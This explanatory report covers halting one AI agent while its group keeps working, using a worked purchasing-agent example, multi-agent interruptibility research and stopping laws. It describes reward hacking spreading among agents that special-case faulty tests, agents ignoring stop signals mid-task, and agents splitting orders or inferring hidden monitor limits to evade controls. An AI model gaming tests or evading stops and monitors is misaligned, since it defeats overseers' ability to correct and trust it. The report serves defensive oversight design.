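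Performance fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchies where one agent directed others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5 to 23.7 percent in chains and groups of equals. Adding an agent to review and correct messages fixed up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

These results favour a hierarchy when a worker gives wrong answers. They are weaker evidence about halts, because the faulty agents kept replying. A group that copes well with wrong answers may still stall if it waits for a halted agent to reply.

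### When others have already copied the stopped agent

An agent's mistakes can also continue after it is stopped if other agents have adopted its methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how agents spread reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing special code for the tests and told agents to write ABORT and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone.

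In several experiments, Vaid gave agents a record of their teammates' work that included a cheat from an earlier experiment. The agent that had written the cheat was no longer running, so this is a fair test of what a stopped agent leaves behind. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 81 of 84 agents cheated too. In another experiment, 44 percent of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheats, and 96 percent did when it contained one.

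Correcting the record helped only partly. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 percent. In a different experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

Warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82 percent cheated if it was labelled as accepted.

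Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of the other 191 agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Where they gave warnings, the share was 12 percent after three rounds.

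Thirty percent of the 191 agents is about 57. Stopping the planted cheater at that point would have removed one of about 58 cheaters, and the others would still have been showing their work to their neighbours. This is an inference, because Vaid never stopped the planted agent during a run, but the experiments with a record support it.

An earlier halt might not have prevented the problem either. Eleven percent is about 21 agents, but only six could see the planted agent's work, so at least 15 must have cheated without its example. Vaid found elsewhere that some agents cheat after seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test. Stopping the first known offender does not help much if the task itself leads other agents to cheat.

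The habit was also less persistent than these figures suggest. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule despite a planted cheater. Judging by the counts, four of the 12 networks worked on this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Among agents that moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Replacing all the agents that saw the cheat, not just the one that wrote it, may therefore prevent most of the extra cheating. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record also works.

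### How a halt changes what other agents learn

The agents in Vaid's experiments responded to the text they were given, but their underlying models did not change. Halts can have a more lasting effect on programs that keep learning as they work. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring the highest reward. Perez cites earlier research showing that a single learner may come to avoid interruptions or to seek them, depending on how it learns.

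*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) extended the problem to several learners, where stopping one can change what the others learn.

Suppose robot A can move boxes alone for a reward of 6, or together with robot B for a reward of 10. If someone stops B while they are working together, they earn nothing. When the probability of a stop is θ, working together earns an average of 10(1 − θ), which is less than 6 once θ is above 40 percent. If B is stopped half the time, A learns that working together is worth only 5 and starts working alone. A may keep working alone long after the interruptions end, because it rarely tries working with B again.

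El Mhamdi and colleagues call a group safely interruptible if the frequency of interruptions does not affect how the agents learn from what they observe. In symbols,

P(Q′ | Q, s, a, θ) = P(Q′ | Q, s, a)

Here Q stands for all the agents' current estimates of what each action is worth, and Q′ for one agent's estimates after its next update. The letter s stands for the situation, and a for the action that the agent connects with the reward. The agents must also keep trying every action in every situation, however often operators interrupt them.

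Whether the condition holds depends on what A can observe. If A sees both robots' actions, it can keep separate estimates for "together, and B worked" and "together, but B had stopped". The first estimate stays at 10 however often B stops. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that learners of this kind can meet the condition if their updates depend only on what they observe. If A sees only its own actions, it combines the two cases into one estimate, and the condition can fail.

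The remedy is to tell A when an interruption occurs, so that it can discard its experience from that time. A then learns only from times when B was free to work, and still values teamwork at 10. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this makes learners safely interruptible even if they see only their own actions.

If operators will stop B half the time from now on, A does better working alone, which earns 6 instead of an average of 5. But if A discards every experience of an interruption, it will keep waiting for a partner that often isn't there. The label is therefore most useful for rare or temporary halts. For frequent ones, A also needs a plan for working without B, which its designers can provide separately without teaching it that B is a bad partner.

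Most language models do not change while in use, but agents built on them often save notes for later tasks. If an agent records "the payment agent does not respond" after a brief halt, it may avoid the payment agent for weeks. Recording that an operator stopped the payment agent, and when it resumed, would prevent this.

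## A procedure for halting one agent, worked through

Evidence from markets, power grids and cloud services supports many of the steps for halting one agent while its group keeps working. Some steps are inferences from other fields, and nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure.

Suppose a company uses three purchasing agents, A, B and C. Each handles 40 purchase requests an hour and could handle 50. An orchestrator assigns the requests. A payments agent pays suppliers 15 minutes after a purchasing agent authorises payment. All of them share a record of suppliers, prices and orders.

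One morning an employee notices that A has agreed to pay a new supplier twice the usual price. At that moment A has 12 open offers, which suppliers could accept at any time, and three authorised payments that have not yet gone out.

### Listing what depends on the agent

Before anything goes wrong, the company needs a list of what depends on A. The orchestrator waits for A's results, the payments agent acts on A's authorisations, and B and C read what A writes in the record. Suppliers are also waiting for answers, and employees are waiting for goods.

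The list should include everything that can still have an effect after A has stopped. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who cancels a task, revokes its key and sees the program exit. But the task has already put a message in the queue of another service, which can still act on it. Zhu and Wang therefore treat keys, queued messages, timers, reservations and delegated tasks as separate things to close. A has left behind its keys, 12 offers and three payment timers.

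Any such list will have gaps. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated through a store that nobody had meant to be a message board. TechTarget, a trade publication, recommends regular shutdown drills to measure response times and check that revoked keys no longer work. Drills on quiet days should also reveal forgotten dependants, because these would stop working when the agent does.

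### Calculating the headroom

Under the headroom formula, a group of three can lose one agent only if each normally runs at no more than two thirds of its capacity. These agents run at 80 percent. With A stopped, B and C can handle 100 of the 120 cases that arrive each hour, so the company has to queue or refuse the other 20.

A queue is tolerable if the halt is short. After three hours, 60 cases are waiting. Once A returns at full speed, the three agents can handle 150 cases an hour, 30 more than arrive, so they clear the queue in two hours. If they take cases in order of arrival, no case waits more than half an hour for an agent. In a longer halt, refusing some cases immediately is kinder because employees can then buy the goods another way.

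B and C might slow down if they ran at their limit. Holding each to 45 cases an hour would leave some slack, but the company would have to turn away 30 cases an hour instead of 20. Adding a fourth agent beforehand would avoid the problem. Each of the four would normally handle 30 cases an hour, and if one stopped, the others would handle 40 each.

The payments agent has no substitute, so the company also needs a way for people to make urgent payments by hand.

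### Choosing the boundary

Stopping only A is enough if the fault is peculiar to A. If all three agents use the same model and instructions, B and C may make the same mistake. Suppose that delaying a case costs $20 on average, that an agent with the fault wastes $50 a case, and that s is the probability that B and C share the fault. It is worth stopping them too when

50s > 20

which means when s is above 40 percent.

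Before deciding, the operator could send the new supplier's message to copies of B and C that cannot spend money. Models do not always respond the same way, so she would need to repeat the test several times. In this example, the copies consistently reject the price, so she stops only A.

The payments agent is harder to classify because it works for all three purchasing agents. Stopping it would block valid payments for B and C, but leaving it running would let A's authorisations take effect. Zhu and Wang solve this by letting a shared agent continue work that has a separate, valid authorisation. The payments agent therefore keeps making payments for B and C but holds any that only A has approved.

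The halt should also cover A's recent entries in the shared record. If A has listed the new supplier as approved, B and C may later trust that listing. The operator should mark these entries as doubtful and have someone check them. Vaid's experiments suggest that a correction may not fully undo the influence of a bad example, so it may be better to hide the entries from B and C until the check is complete.

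### Blocking new actions and revoking authority

The operator should first block anything new from A. Asking A to stop is not enough. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured whether agents obey signals from the systems they use, such as a server's request to leave. Compliance depended on the model when an agent first sought access, and it was weaker once the agent was mid-task. To stop a running agent, the paper recommends ending its process and revoking its keys.

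The stop functions in agent software can also fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents. The tests used small programs without an AI model, and each action added a line to a log, so Khan could see whether an action happened after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout.

Five of the frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action, but in all five, another action running in parallel could go ahead during the pause. A person might refuse a payment and find that an e-mail from the same step had already gone out. Khan also found actions that took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout, and actions that ran twice after a restart.

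When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through during a pause. This happened every time a model planned the risky combination of parallel actions. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time and the fault did not appear, so it may be uncommon in everyday use.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that checks every outside action before it happens. In the tests it blocked all the measured failures and added about a thousandth of a second to each change. It works only if the agent cannot bypass it. For A, such a gate would have to cover the ordering system, e-mail, the shared record and the payments agent.

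Zhu and Wang's smaller tests support the same conclusion. Three runs cancelled the task or withdrew its authority without adding a barrier at the service that would carry out the action, and a scheduled action went through in all three. Four other runs rejected the action. The tests did not involve real outside services.

After closing the gate, the operator revokes A's keys. This is safe only if A does not share them with B and C. She also needs a separate key that can withdraw A's offers and cancel its payments but cannot create new ones. Without it, the company would be like a trading firm that cannot close its positions because an exchange has blocked all its orders.

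### Sorting the unfinished work

The 12 offers and three payments need individual decisions. The operator could sort them like this:

| Unfinished work | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to regular suppliers at normal prices | 4 | Finish: B takes them over |
| Doubtful offers that no supplier has accepted | 6 | Reverse: the company withdraws them |
| Offers that the new supplier has accepted and says it has shipped | 2 | Freeze: a person decides |
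| Payment for goods that have arrived and passed a check | 1 | Finish: the payments agent sends it |
| Duplicate payment | 1 | Reverse: the payments agent cancels it |
| Deposit to the new supplier | 1 | Freeze: a person decides |

The idea of reversing steps comes from an old database technique called a saga. Developers divide a long task into steps and give each step an action that offsets it. For a purchase, the offsetting actions might be cancelling the order, releasing the delivery slot and requesting a refund.

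*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that permission to take a step should include permission to offset it. The permission that let A make an offer would then also let someone withdraw it, even if no agent had the whole plan. The paper calls this proposal highly contestable. It also notes that the cancellation has to reach every agent that received part of the task, which is difficult if those agents can check permissions without contacting a central service.

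Some steps cannot be offset. If the new supplier has shipped the goods, the company can pay double or refuse the delivery and risk a dispute. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* recommends showing the user this choice before stopping the task, since a correct stop still leaves the user without what they asked for. For A, that would mean asking the department that ordered the goods. But asking before the gate closes would give A time to make more bad purchases, so it is better to ask afterwards.

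Frozen work needs a deadline. A supplier waiting for a deposit may cancel, and a forgotten payment may bring a late fee.

### Telling the others and sharing out the work

The orchestrator should receive a message that an operator has halted A, rather than an error or no reply. The message should list the affected cases, what happened to them, and when the next update will come. Without it, an orchestrator that retries each failed request three times would send 160 requests an hour for A's 40 cases.

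Google's advice on error codes and El Mhamdi and colleagues' results on learning programs both support using a distinct signal. The claim that agents built on language models would respond as well is an inference. The signal should also carry proof that it came from an authorised person, or an outsider could fake it to divert work.

The company can then send B and C the 100 cases an hour they can handle, with urgent ones first. B and C should start from the employees' original requests, not from A's notes. The orchestrator should hold the other 20 cases, since B and C would lose time receiving and rejecting them.

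### Preventing further automatic stops

The first halt can make healthy agents look suspicious. B and C each go from 40 cases an hour to 50, a rise of 25 percent. A software circuit breaker that stops any agent running 20 percent above its usual rate would stop both. Each agent's share of the orders also rises from a third to a half, which might trigger a rule against one agent taking too much of the work.

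The company could suspend these two rules during the halt but keep others, such as a limit on the price of a purchase. It could require a person to approve any further stop, because if B stopped too, C could handle only 50 of the 120 cases. AWS adopted a similar limit on automatic removals after its 2025 outage, but applying the idea to agents is an inference. The limit on further stops should not protect an agent that is causing serious harm, however much capacity the company would lose.

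### Restarting on conditions

A should return when the company has met stated conditions, not when a timer runs out:

- Someone has found out why A accepted the price and has corrected the cause.
- A rejects the original message and similar ones in repeated tests.
- Someone has accounted for all 12 offers and all three payments.
- B and C can no longer read A's false entries as facts.
- A has new keys, and the orchestrator knows when to send it work.

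Zhu and Wang provide a useful rule for the third condition. Their procedure has three possible results: the old authority can no longer cause any action, it still can, or its status is unknown. If a service doesn't answer, the result is unknown, however long the operator waits.

A gradual return is safer but lengthens the queue. If A handles 10 cases in its first hour and 25 in its second before returning to full speed, the queue grows from 60 cases to 70, then falls to 65, and the agents need a little over two more hours to clear it. Recovery takes about four hours instead of two. Employees may have bought some of the goods elsewhere by then, so the orchestrator should check whether each case is still needed.

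### Three ways to stop the same agent

The table compares three ways of stopping A for three hours. In the abrupt stop, someone ends A's program and does nothing else. In the full halt, the company stops the payments agent and all three purchasing agents but does not settle their unfinished work.

| | Abrupt stop of A | Orderly stop of A | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases waiting after three hours | 120, because nobody reassigns A's work | 60 | 360 |
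| Time to clear them at full speed | 4 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| A's 12 open offers | Suppliers can still accept them | The company settles ten and freezes two | Suppliers can still accept them |
| A's three payments | All go out when their timers end | One goes out, one is cancelled and one is frozen | None goes out, and nor do any for B and C |
| If B and C share the fault | They keep making bad purchases | They keep making bad purchases | They stop too |

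The full halt delays six times as many cases as the orderly stop, but it is the only one of the three that helps if the fault is shared. It would also be reasonable if the shared record were so corrupted that nobody could tell which entries were true. Most purchases can wait a few hours, so a full halt does limited damage here.

The abrupt stop is worse than the orderly one on every line of the table except the last, where they are equal. However, anyone with access to the server can do it immediately, which is one advantage the table leaves out.

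### Existing proposals for groups of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes multi-level circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade services. The mildest response would raise the cost of transactions or limit how quickly certain agents could act. The most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. Possible triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. Full activity would resume only after an analysis had classified the problem and, if necessary, the overseers had contained it.

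In the purchasing example, a mild response might limit A to 10 cases an hour. The group could then handle 110 of 120 cases an hour, so the company would have to queue or refuse only 10. But A would still waste $500 an hour at $50 a case, compared with $2,000 at its normal speed. Slowing an agent is therefore best when the evidence against it is weak.

Tomašev and colleagues also want overseers to track every task an agent has passed to others, so that they can interrupt those tasks too. They did not test the proposal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests similar circuit breakers for markets shared by several organisations. It points out that no single organisation can reach the whole system in such a market, so the organisations would need to agree in advance who can pause what.

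*SYLVA* (2026) comes closer to a test. It describes a market of AI agents with circuit breakers that already run on Starknet, a blockchain network. But its large experiments were simulations that introduced hazards separately. Its invoice task always had the same four steps, and *SYLVA* did not test groups of different models. These results cannot show how such a circuit breaker would behave if several things went wrong at once in a group like the purchasing agents.

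Khan's gate has the best experimental support of these proposals, but it only blocks new actions. Khan did not study how the other agents responded to the halt.

### What the law requires

Perez found binding stopping requirements in only seven of the 40 laws, standards and policies he examined. Three of them provide for stopping an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's AI law. The others mostly provide for stopping a service or one use of it.

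Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk systems are those the Act regulates strictly because they could affect health, safety or fundamental rights. An agent that buys ordinary supplies would probably not be one.

The Act does not define a safe state or specify the order in which to stop a system's parts. If the rule covered A, it would be unclear whether ending A's program was enough while suppliers could still accept its 12 offers. A company using a high-risk system must suspend the system if the company has reason to think it presents a risk, but no public authority has the power to use the built-in stop.

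The requirement will take effect on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards. Those standards could still explain what a safe state means for an agent.

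The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026 that has not become law, would require large developers to be able to stop a model's output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. According to Perez, the bill would also require developers to preserve the model and its records when they stop it, but it sets no order for the four measures.

Perez proposes two layers of legal duties. The first would require everyone who controls part of an agent, such as the model provider and the company using it, to be able to stop that part. Under the second, a public agency could order the companies that supply computing power or connections to interrupt a specific activity in an emergency. The order would state the conditions for restarting and would expire after a short time unless the agency renewed it.

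The second layer is for cases in which a stop fails. Equipment controlled by an agent would need a manual stop that anyone nearby could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service running without the AI system, and important records would stay where the agent could not change them.

Perez would also require a delay before certain irreversible actions. The 15-minute wait before payments in the example is one such delay, and without it A's three payments would already have gone out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends similar delays to slow chain reactions in markets. The drawback is that on ordinary days every supplier waits a little longer for its money.

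### When an orderly stop is too slow

An agent that is attacking other computers or trying to disable its controls may do great damage while someone sorts through its unfinished work. This is a good reason to block new actions first, but such an agent may get past the block. The operator should then end its program, revoke its keys and disconnect it from the network, all at the same time, and accept the loss of its unfinished work.

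For A, the company can lose at most roughly $75,000 this way, if each of the 12 offers and three payments is worth $5,000. If the operator thinks A could do more damage than that in the next few minutes, she should not wait. The calculation would be different for an agent running a chemical plant. Perez explains that cutting the power to such a plant can cause the explosion or leak that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut it down in a set order.

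Deciding to halt an agent also takes time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity if they haven't identified a false alarm within 30 minutes. In that time, A could handle another 20 cases. OpenAI says it wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems.

### Whether people would use the procedure

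A long procedure may make people reluctant to stop anything. Perez gives the example of pilots, who must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable but do so in only about 3 percent of such cases. In February 2026, passengers on an escalator in Massachusetts walked past a trapped man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he later died.

The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents cannot prove that the campaign worked, but they suggest that a simple action and regular reminders may help.

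The company could therefore give every employee on duty a button that blocks A's new actions and alerts the operator, who carries out the remaining steps. If someone presses it by mistake and the operator lifts the block after 15 minutes, about five cases have to wait, which costs only $100 using the earlier figures. In the same 15 minutes, a faulty A would handle 10 cases and waste $500. Pressing the button is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above 20 percent.

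OpenAI's 30-minute rule also makes a stop more likely, because staff need a reason to let the activity continue. But if most alarms are false, people may start dismissing them without looking closely.

### Where markets and power grids are poor guides

A grid operator can watch the frequency and an exchange can watch the price, but a group of agents has no single measurement like these. Agent A could complete 40 cases an hour with no errors and still be buying from a fraudulent supplier. The company would have to combine several signs, such as unusual prices, new suppliers and repeated changes to bank details.

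Sometimes no single action looks serious enough to justify a halt. Perez cites a study of agents that drifted towards forbidden actions. A simple monitor detected about 95 percent of the violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A monitor that follows a sequence of actions may therefore work better than a threshold on one quantity, though a company would have to test it on its own agents.

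The headroom calculation can also mislead if the agents share a model and therefore its faults. Tomašev and colleagues point out that copies of one model may coordinate better because they are similar, but the same similarity makes them poor backups for one another. Running one of the three on a different model might help if the models do not make the same mistakes.

A company with enough computing power can start a new agent in minutes, whereas a grid operator cannot build a power station during a blackout. If A's problem came from a bad instruction that the other agents never received, a fresh copy of A could take the 20 surplus cases an hour.

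Finally, agents can adapt to the rule that is supposed to stop them. An agent that needs approval for purchases above $10,000 might split a $16,000 order into two. Traders can also adapt in this way, but a power line cannot change its behaviour to avoid a relay, so markets are a better guide than grids here.

Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring details from the agents to make such evasion harder. The company could do this and still tell the agents what to do when another agent stops. But an agent might work out a hidden limit from the halts it observes, so the company would also need to look for orders just below that limit.
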